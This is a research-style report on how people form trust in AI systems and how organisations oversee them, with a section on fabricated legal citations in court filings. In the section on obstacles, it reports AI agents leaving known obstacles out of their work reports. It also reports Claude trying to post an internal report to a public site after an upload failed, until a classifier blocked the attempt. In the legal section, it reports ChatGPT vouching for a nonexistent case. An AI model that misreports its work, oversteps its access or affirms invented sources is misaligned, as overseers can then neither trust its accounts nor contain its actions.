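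Dreyfuss and Raux showed real exchanges of this kind to 905 current or expecting parents. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were understandable errors for about half the parents and strange errors for the rest. Other parents had rated the two sets as equally unhelpful. Strange errors lowered estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than understandable ones did, and lowered trust 75% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of the parents who had seen strange errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it.

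Users rate most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so the parents who left probably missed out on helpful answers. Strange errors have the advantage that people notice them. A parent who asked about car seats won't act on advice about baby food, but in other settings a plausible wrong answer might go unnoticed.

In an extension of the theory to AI that improves over time, the firm does best to start with no AI, then use it where it is better than people, and finally use it for everything. A firm that projects skips the middle stage. In the logistic example, it will only keep an AI whose average over both kinds of task beats the people's 50.5%. It would therefore reject an AI that solved 45% of each kind, even though that AI would be nearly twice as good as people on the hard tasks. Once the AI passes 50.5%, the firm can settle on using it for everything, including easy tasks on which people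 are still far better.

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection an error. A new user has to start from some expectation, and someone who judged every task separately would learn slowly and might miss out on a useful system. Projection misleads more when the tasks that are hard for AI differ from those that are hard for people. On these maths problems, difficulty for GPT-3.5 did not follow human difficulty at all. The link is closer on METR's software tasks, where agents generally fail more often on tasks that take people longer.

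### Which skills people group together

A single ability score is a simplification, because people don't expect a good mathematician to know Japanese literature. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the **human generalisation function**, their term for what a person believes about a system's answer to one question after seeing its answer to another. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects from mathematics to law. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to a second question, and could then change their estimate.

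For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one did not change what people expected of it on the other. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds and sampled those more heavily, so the dataset overstates how often people generalise. The lack of effect in most random pairs counts against the simplest account of how demonstrations mislead, in which one brilliant proof convinces people that AI can do anything. A reader who hears about the Riemann proof may expect more of AI in physics but not in taking medical notes.

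Where people do generalise, a better model can give worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, and the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic, so it is right every time. After seeing the second handle multivariable calculus, they trust it with all of mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common, it is right on two out of three.

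The general formula is

$$\text{performance in use} = \sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

where *h*(*x*|*f*) is the share of use that people give to question *x* when they have model *f*, and *t* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It resembles Zhao's formula for the probability of failure, but here the mix of demands depends on the model, because people choose their questions after seeing what it can do.

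Whether the second model is worse depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong one loses *c* points. Over one question of each kind, the first model scores 1 and the second scores 2 − *c*. The second is better when a mistake does less harm than a right answer does good, and worse when it does more.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined a model of how people generalise with the answers of real language models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when the stakes were low, but when they were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them, because a short interaction left people overconfident. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the same could happen with any model if people expand its use faster than its abilities grow. The researchers calculated this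 from people's stated expectations and didn't observe anyone using a model for real tasks.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a failure known as "potemkin understanding", in which a language model may define metaphor correctly and then do badly at picking out metaphors in a text. A person who understood the definition would find that easy. A model that could do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus would show a similar failure.

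People also carry an impression from one task to the next when they know the same system is doing both. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 participants work with an AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted its answers so that its accuracy on each task was fixed. If a participant's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. About a third of the impression therefore carried over, whereas the observer in the theory carries over all of it or none.

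Participants then revised their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, would require. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that someone expects an AI to be 80% accurate and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen it get 8 out of 10 answers right. The AI then gets only 4 of the next 10 right. Bayes' rule would lower her estimate to 60% (12 right out of 20), but with half that revision she would still expect 70%.

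Biswas and colleagues think rational users would reset their beliefs for each new task. But some carry-over seems reasonable, because a system that does well on one task is often better in general. Users' slowness to correct their beliefs is harder to defend, because it can prolong unwarranted distrust as well as unwarranted trust. In this experiment, people's decisions to rely on the AI followed their beliefs about it more than its performance.

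### Long answers, confident wording and a human manner

How an answer reads affects trust too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a language model's answer and explanation (from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini) and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were.

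People were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, scoring about 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The models' internal probabilities distinguished them better, at 0.75 to 0.78. So the models contained information about likely errors that people couldn't get from the explanations.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People had more confidence in answers that began with "I am sure" than in those that began with "I am not sure", which is sensible if the wording reflects how likely the answer is to be right. They also had more confidence in longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score for telling them apart (discrimination) was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only an answer and a statement of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues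 did not vary fluency separately, so their results do not show how much trust comes from good prose.

They also simulated a remedy by matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they did overrule the model, they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on those questions. Specialists, or anyone with time to look things up, might gain more from being told that the model is unsure. The remedy also needs an informative confidence signal, and the Princeton group found that the confidence agents report often isn't informative.

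Many people know that AI makes mistakes. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States and found wide awareness of failures that show up in the output, such as **hallucination** (fabricated content presented as fact). But knowing that AI hallucinates isn't enough to know how often it does so on a particular task or which answers to doubt.

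A human name and a friendly tone don't raise trust in a chatbot everywhere. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,400 people in several countries. The most human-like version of the chatbot struck users as more human but did not change their view of the abilities that matter for factual accuracy, and its effects on trust and engagement differed around the world. In the maths experiment, Morgan's human manner strengthened the link between people's expectations for easy problems and their expectations for hard ones. By the end, those two expectations were uncorrelated in the black-box group.

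People project their preferences onto AI as well. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked participants to make economic choices, for example between a safe and a risky payment, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also expected the AI to share their individual tastes, and those with more experience of AI predicted no better. This matters for agents that make choices that may have no single right answer, such as which investment or flight to pick for someone.

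He and colleagues show that when users hold such beliefs, an improvement in the AI can leave them worse off. Suppose a user perceives only half of the distance between the AI's choices and her own. If her loss grows with the square of that distance, she expects a quarter of the true loss. If she chooses for herself, she loses 2 units in effort and error. When the true loss from delegating is 10, she expects 2.5 and does the job herself. If developers reduce the true loss to 6, she expects 1.5, delegates, and loses 6 instead of 2.

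### When people see how often the AI fails

If projection determines whether people use an AI, one that fails on easy tasks should lose more users than one that fails equally often on hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 adults in the United States in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

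Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the number of failures increased. But whether the failures were easy or hard made little difference. People bid an average of 23 cents after seeing easy failures and 25 after seeing hard ones, a gap that chance could explain. The researchers designed the study to detect a gap of about 5 cents, so a smaller effect may exist. On a questionnaire, easy failures lowered people's expectations of AI slightly more than hard ones did.

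The bids also fit with slow correction. Someone who cared only about the expected payoff would bid 25 cents for a 50% chance of the reward, so the average bids correspond to chances of 54%, 48% and 42%. The success rate participants had seen fell by 40 points, from 90% to 50%, while the implied chance fell by only 12. Caution about gambling may explain part of this, and so may participants' doubts about their skill at writing the instructions they had to give the tool.

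Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a pattern of errors unlike a human's as long as the pattern is clear. The amount of evidence may also matter. Participants in the maths study had seen only one result when they revised their estimates, so they had little information besides the difficulty of the task. Those in the diagram study had seen ten results and a summary that gave the error rate. If this explains the difference between the studies, showing people a simple count of failures would weaken projection, but neither study tested this directly.

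The studies from 2026 therefore support the view that impressions carry over between tasks and change too slowly. The special damage done by failures on easy tasks looks less certain than it did in 2025. None of these experiments tested how people judge a model from late 2026. The AI in Biswas and colleagues' experiment followed a script, and Anthis and colleagues introduced the errors on purpose. If the newest models make fewer mistakes that people find silly, how hard a task is for people may have become a better guide to whether a model can do it. Users would also see fewer failures, which would give them less chance to learn where the models still fail.

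## How trust, scope and reduced checking feed one another

Once an organisation has adopted an AI system, it learns about the system's errors mostly from its own reviewers. Its **oversight policy** determines which outputs a person checks before they take effect, so it affects how many errors are recorded as well as how many do harm.

### Fewer checks, fewer reported errors

Suppose a clinic's AI note-taker writes 1,000 notes a month, 40 of them with an error, and doctors spot the error in 80% of the bad notes they review. If they review every note, they catch 32 errors and miss 8. If they review a random quarter, they see only 10 of the bad notes and catch 8. The 2 they miss and the 30 nobody reviews go into patients' records. Reported errors fall from 32 to 8 while errors left in the records rise from 8 to 32, although the program's accuracy has not changed.

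For *N* cases, an error rate *e*, a share *r* that people review and a share *d* of errors that reviewers spot,

$$\text{caught} = N e\,r d \qquad\qquad \text{missed} = N e\,(1 - r d)$$

A manager who sees only the errors caught could mistake the drop for an improvement and give the program more work. Suppose the clinic adds 200 referral letters a month, which are harder, and the program gets 10% of them wrong. The doctors again review a quarter.

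| Work and checking | Errors made | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 notes, all reviewed | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 1,000 notes, a quarter reviewed | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| 1,000 notes and 200 letters, a quarter reviewed | 60 | 12 | 48 |

After the expansion, the clinic's log still lists far fewer errors than in the first month, but six times as many errors reach patients.

The clinic can correct for reviewing fewer notes by dividing the errors caught by the notes reviewed. This gives 32 out of 1,000 and then 8 out of 250, which are both 3.2%. But if the doctors also read less carefully and spot only 40% of the errors in front of them, the figure drops to 1.6% and the program again seems to have improved. To find out how much reviewers miss, someone has to plant known errors or re-check a sample more carefully.

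Some missed errors are discovered later, for instance when a pharmacist calls. If a quarter of them are discovered in time for the clinic to count them, the log shows 34 errors under full review and 16 under quarter review. Less checking makes the log look better unless every missed error is discovered.

The clinic may still be right to check less. Reviewing all the notes instead of a quarter of them takes 750 more reviews and stops 24 more errors, or about one error for every 31 extra reviews. If the program got only 0.4% of its notes wrong, stopping one error would take over 300 reviews.

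### How checking changes with experience

Vendors of coding agents have unusually detailed data on how people supervise AI, because their logs record what users approve and when they step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions chose automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 chose it in over 40%.

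Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a "steady accumulation of trust", and adds that some users may be changing a default that never suited them. Selection could also contribute, because users who reach 750 sessions are probably those for whom the agent has worked well. The figures therefore don't show how much any one user's checking declined.

The longest stretches of independent work also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. The increase partly reversed after mid-January, and the median stretch stayed at around 45 seconds throughout.

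Anthropic examined individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending an email, made by agents that other companies built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Both percentages are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

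Psychologists were studying **automation complacency**, or poor monitoring of an automated system, long before chatbots. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that it arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Experts are prone to it too, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. A doctor who reads AI notes between patients is in this position, and she may skim them because the next patient is waiting, whatever she thinks of the program.

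People can check AI output less even if their trust in it hasn't grown. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior and trust as a state of mind. People can also rely on a system because they want to save time or reduce their workload. The paper cites a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers reported less cognitive effort when using generative AI. Giving such workers time to check would probably help more than telling them that AI makes mistakes.

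### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users of Claude Code also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks these users have stopped approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. This may well be better supervision, since it saves a person's attention for the moments that need it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

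Across all users, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. If the mix of reasons was the same for new and experienced users, experienced users corrected Claude or gave it context in about 3% of turns, compared with 1.6% for new users. Experienced users may also have had more to correct because they set harder tasks. Interrupting helps only if the user notices the problem before it causes harm. Programmers can usually test code before releasing it, but Anthropic acknowledges that in law or medicine, checking an answer may take as much expertise as writing it.

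Comparing the two kinds of supervision requires knowing how many errors each catches. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which Anthropic published in August, describes an experiment that tested the approval prompts. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

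Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which examines each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

In the formula above, the testers reviewed everything (*r* = 1) but spotted few errors (*d* = 0.136), so they stopped a smaller share of errors than the clinic's doctors would by reading a quarter of the notes attentively (*r* × *d* = 0.2). A rule that a person must approve every action can therefore look strict but stop few errors. Users who switch off prompts they were clicking through anyway may lose little protection.

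Keeping both checks would have raised the total only from 937 to 943, because the testers caught just 6 commands that the classifier missed. The testers were also less likely to refuse commands that the classifier let through (5%) than those it blocked (15%). An organisation that assumes its human and automated checks fail independently will overestimate how safe the combination is.

The testers had no codebase of their own at risk, so a developer with something to lose might do better. The commands were obviously dangerous, so the test is little guide to how well people catch subtle mistakes, and the comparison leaves out how often the classifier blocks something harmless. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product. Its data from real use also favor the classifier, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual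 approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

People still exercise judgment when they are asked about decisions that merit it. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, which on its own proves little because most commands are safe, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. An oversight policy that asks for fewer, larger decisions may therefore lead people to check more carefully. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

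### Obstacles that the agent leaves out

A supervisor who no longer follows each step depends heavily on the agent's own account of its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the omission of known obstacles among the system card's main findings.

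Suppose an agent has to match a month's invoices against payments, and one supplier's file is missing. It matches the rest and reports that the job is done. Every line may be accurate, so a reviewer could check each one and find nothing wrong. She would notice the missing supplier only if she knew which suppliers should have been included.

Such omissions lower the catch rate even under full review. Suppose half of the clinic's 40 bad notes leave something out, and doctors spot only 20% of omissions but still 80% of other errors. If they read every note, they would catch 16 ordinary errors and 4 omissions, and miss 20 errors instead of 8.

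An agent may also find a harmful way around an obstacle. Anthropic describes a case at the company where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt. Without that check, a user who read only that the report had been shared might have been satisfied.

In OpenAI's tests, the new models left obstacles out of their reports more often than the previous model did, but the tests don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so how complete a model's reports are can depend on the product it runs in.

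### What pushes organisations to check less

The promised savings may determine how much checking happens before anyone has measured how often the AI makes errors. Suppose a doctor takes six minutes to write a note and three to review one that the AI wrote. For 1,000 notes, that is 100 hours of writing or 50 hours of reviewing. If the clinic bought the program on the promise of an 80% saving and allotted time accordingly, the doctor has only 20 hours, enough to review 400 notes. With the figures used earlier, about 27 bad notes a month would then reach patients' records instead of 8, without anyone having decided that this was acceptable.

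Rivals' announcements add to the pressure, partly because managers treat them as evidence that a system works. A firm that sees three competitors adopt a system may assume that they tested it, when each of them may have assumed the same about the others. Companies also tend to make announcements before they have full results. The payments firm Klarna, for example, publicised how much work its chatbot was doing and later returned to hiring people. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that if several organisations in a sector buy the same system, a shared weakness can cause failures in all of them at once.

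After the purchase, sunk costs make bad news harder to accept. The licence fee can't be recovered, so it shouldn't affect the decision to continue, but the manager who signed the contract has a reason to treat an error log with few entries as a sign of success. Some reluctance to abandon the system is rational, because if the clinic has dismissed its typists, it would have to hire and train new ones.

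Besides giving the demonstration, vendors often hold the usage logs, choose what to publish from them and set the defaults. Anthropic made automated checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in the same announcement said that business users who had adopted it produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). That may be a sound trade-off, given the experiment with the 1,053 testers, but a change in the vendor's settings altered the oversight policy of many customers at once. Vendors also encourage customers to be bolder. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argue, like Anthropic, that models can already do more than people ask of them.

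Staff also loosen the checks on their own. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had made the rule broad enough to allow almost any command. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted the classifier because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. In a company where staff bypass checks, a manager who relies on the written policy would wrongly believe that people were reviewing the AI's actions.

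These logs show that people relax the checks but rarely show why. The cause could be a deadline, a budget, a good track record or irritation with prompts, which would all look the same in the data but need different remedies.

### Whether deployment outruns verification

Many people suspect that organisations deploy AI faster than anyone verifies its reliability, and counts of reported incidents seem to support this. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index's totals of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and interprets the rise as a sign of a widening gap between the pace of deployment and the capacity to assure safety.

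Ibrahim and colleagues looked for over-reliance in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. They used three language models to classify, from the title and description of each of its 1,339 entries, whether people had relied on AI without adequate checking. Of these entries, 147 incidents between 2015 and 2025, or 11% of the total, were flagged by all three models. The yearly number rose as AI spread, but the share of all incidents held roughly steady, so these data don't show over-reliance growing faster than AI incidents in general.

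The labels are rough. One of the researchers coded 100 of the incidents by hand and agreed with the models on 78. If the error rates in that sample held for the whole database, only about 100 of the 147 would be genuine cases, and the models would have missed around 200 others. Hindsight also biases the labels, because almost any amount of checking looks inadequate after a failure.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how often people used AI without an incident. Recorded incidents rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, but if use doubled over the same period, the number of incidents per use fell by about a fifth. Like the clinic's log, the databases also contain only the errors that somebody noticed and reported. They rely on public reports, mostly from news and trade media, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains, so more press interest in AI would raise the count even if the number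 of errors stayed the same. *The Watchtower Imperative* calls the totals severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the legal thresholds for reporting are high. That is plausible, but it leaves the trend uncertain.

Anthropic's study suggests the opposite, that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, while even the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's working stretches was about 42 minutes. Anthropic notes that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is in human working time and its own is how long the agent ran. Data from the company's own staff is better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled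 (according to Claude's own classification), while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Most use also looked cautious. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Anthropic also cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in real use tended to be simple and supervised by people. But 0.8% of those tool calls is still about 8,000 actions, and Anthropic can't see whether a person reviewed the work later or whether some of the riskiest calls were only tests.

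The overhang concerns capability, and it can exist even when reliability has not been adequately verified. An agent that succeeds at five-hour tasks half the time may be used for forty-minute tasks on which nobody has measured its error rate. Its users would then be asking too little of it by Anthropic's standard while still relying on it more than their evidence supports.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor of the Princeton reliability group, gives a broader reason to doubt that deployment is advancing rapidly. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products on them, deciding to adopt those products, and diffusion, the wider process by which use spreads. Diffusion can require changes to organisations, norms and laws, and it is slow in safety-critical work. Narayanan and Kapoor had surveyed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals,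 such as criminal risk and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They see safety as a major reason, since complex models are harder to test for every condition they will encounter.

One example is a tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. This shows why caution is sensible, but the hospitals were already using the tool, so they evidently hadn't been cautious enough. Slow adoption limits how many institutions use a system, but it doesn't guarantee that those institutions have tested it. It also doesn't stop a doctor or lawyer from using a chatbot without asking anyone. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but objects to using this to play down AI's impact.

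Slow adoption can also do harm. Suppose that before the clinic bought the program, its tired doctors got 6% of their notes wrong and nobody reviewed them, so 60 bad notes a month got through. With the AI and a quarter of its notes reviewed, 32 get through, which is four times as many as under full review but about half as many as before. If the clinic had refused the program because it makes mistakes, 60 bad notes a month would still be getting through. A clinic can even over-rely on the program and under-use it at the same time, if staff trust it with referral letters it handles badly and refuse it the routine notes it handles well.

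To decide between these views, researchers would need a representative sample of deployments, including those where nothing went wrong. For each, they would record the stakes, when the system went live and whether anyone had tested it on the task by then. If most high-stakes systems had passed such a test first, Narayanan and Kapoor's account would look right, at least for official adoption. If a large and growing share had not, organisations would be deploying AI faster than they verify it, even if few incidents had been reported. The case for under-use depends on how the error rates of people and AI compare on work that organisations still refuse to give to AI.

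Someone would also have to check a random sample of the outputs that nobody reviews. In the clinic, a careful audit of 300 of the 750 unread notes would find about 12 errors on average, more than the doctors had reported for the whole month.

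## Law: invented citations in court filings

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-4, had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez found in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that this figure came from a comparison with people who take the exam in Illinois in February, many of whom failed it the previous July. GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile when compared with July test takers. Martínez estimated that it ranked at about the 48th percentile overall among people who had passed, and at about the 15th on the essays.

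Even by the lower figures, the program passed, but the exam doesn't test whether a candidate can cite cases accurately. Candidates apply general rules to facts they are given, and they can do well without naming a single case. A court filing has to say exactly where to find each precedent. The citation "925 F.3d 1339" points to page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. A language model trained on thousands of citations can produce a correctly formatted one for a decision that doesn't exist, and even a perfect exam score would not show how often it does this. The score seems relevant because people judge the model as they would a person, and a person who knows enough law to pass would know when she was making up a case.

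### What the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* believed and checked

The bar-exam claim can't have caused the most famous invented citations, because a New York law firm filed them on March 1, 2023, two weeks before GPT-4 came out. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's June 2023 sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from press reports and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

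The lawyer first asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended the deadline. He then asked for supporting case law, and for more cases. A search engine returns no results when it finds no match, but ChatGPT produced case names, judges and excerpts from opinions. At least six of the cases did not exist.

Schwartz confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases in his firm's research service, but he couldn't find the full text of a third, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. He told the court he had supposed it was unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said. It is unclear from the order whether he searched before the first filing or only before a second one in April, but either way he presented *Varghese* to the court after failing to find it.

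A second lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but looked up none of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Avianca's lawyers were the first to report the problem, writing two weeks later that they could not locate seven of the decisions.

When the court demanded copies, Schwartz and LoDuca submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. Schwartz didn't admit where the cases came from until late May. Judge Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for research, but he found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court. He imposed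 a joint $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. If they had told the truth in March or April, he wrote, the record "would look quite different".

The order gives some support to both of the usual explanations, but each applies to a different stage of Schwartz's conduct. His mistaken impression of ChatGPT explains why he expected real cases, and his firm's poor access to federal law explains why he needed another source. Neither explains why he relied on a case he had searched for and not found. The two cases he confirmed may have reassured him, but two successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 78%, and his third search had failed.

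### Explanations given under threat of a penalty

Other lawyers have given judges various explanations for invented citations. In *Superb Motors v. Deo* (2026), a New York lawyer blamed viruses and malware on his computer. In 2023, a Colorado lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, falsely blamed a legal intern. *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reviewed 23 cases in which courts had sanctioned lawyers. In many, the judge noted that admitting AI use was the simplest way to avoid or reduce a penalty.

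Such explanations are poor evidence of why lawyers relied on AI. A lawyer facing a fine has more reason to mention a broken computer or an unfamiliar program than to admit that he chose not to read the cases. Data on who gets caught is somewhat better evidence. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that they overwhelmingly came from solo practitioners or small firms. That fits with heavy workloads and small research budgets, as in Schwartz's firm. But small firms handle a lot of litigation, so the finding doesn't show that their lawyers make these errors more often per filing.

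Sometimes a user may rely on AI without having decided to, and without having a high opinion of chatbots. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a guest post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary internet search.

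### What a count of court decisions can show

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began a database called *AI Hallucination Cases* to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Many entries record a warning and no penalty.

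The total has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. A late April 2026 copy of the database from Charlotin's site listed 1,352. The legal-data company Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 on October 10, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported 2,334 on November 23.

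The number of new cases appears to be falling, though the running total can only rise. Robert reports 462 new cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. He also thinks the total is small, "all things considered".

Some of the decline may disappear as the database becomes more complete. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 decisions for earlier years. The database held 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 230 older decisions since then. Just 86 late additions would raise the third quarter's total to the current figure for the first. Decisions also come after filings, sometimes by months, so a case decided in early 2026 may involve the output of a chatbot from the previous year.

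The earlier sharp rise is just as hard to interpret. By Vaquill's count, American entries involving a lawyer went from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in 2026 by October. Lawyers probably did use AI much more in 2025, but that was also the year someone started collecting the cases. Charlotin now finds them with the help of referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and judges know what to look for.

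Charlotin's database also misses cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared it in early June with the warnings that Lexis and Westlaw, the two big legal databases, attach to such decisions. Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, Lexis 889 and Westlaw 797. About two-thirds of Charlotin's were federal, although state courts handle the vast majority of American lawsuits. This may be largely because federal records are easier to search.

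Nobody knows how many court filings people have written with AI. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares more than 955 American cases with the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023 and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 lawsuits. That figure shows how large the court system is, but it includes all the lawsuits in which nobody used AI. If people used AI in a tenth of the lawsuits and courts noticed one bad filing in ten, the rate among lawsuits involving AI would be one in 410, a hundred times higher. Both assumptions are invented to show how much the rate depends on these unknown numbers.

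A court could replace such guesses with a measurement by drawing a random sample of filings, checking every citation, and asking the signers whether they had used AI.

Of the 1,492 American entries in the database that Vaquill counted in October, 885 involved people who represented themselves and 587 involved lawyers. People who represent themselves often can't afford a lawyer, let alone a subscription to a legal database. Most of the lawyers' entries don't name the AI tool, so the database can't be used to tell which products are safest. Among those that do, ChatGPT is the most common, but around 30 to 40 name a product made for lawyers.

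### Legal research tools and their advertised accuracy

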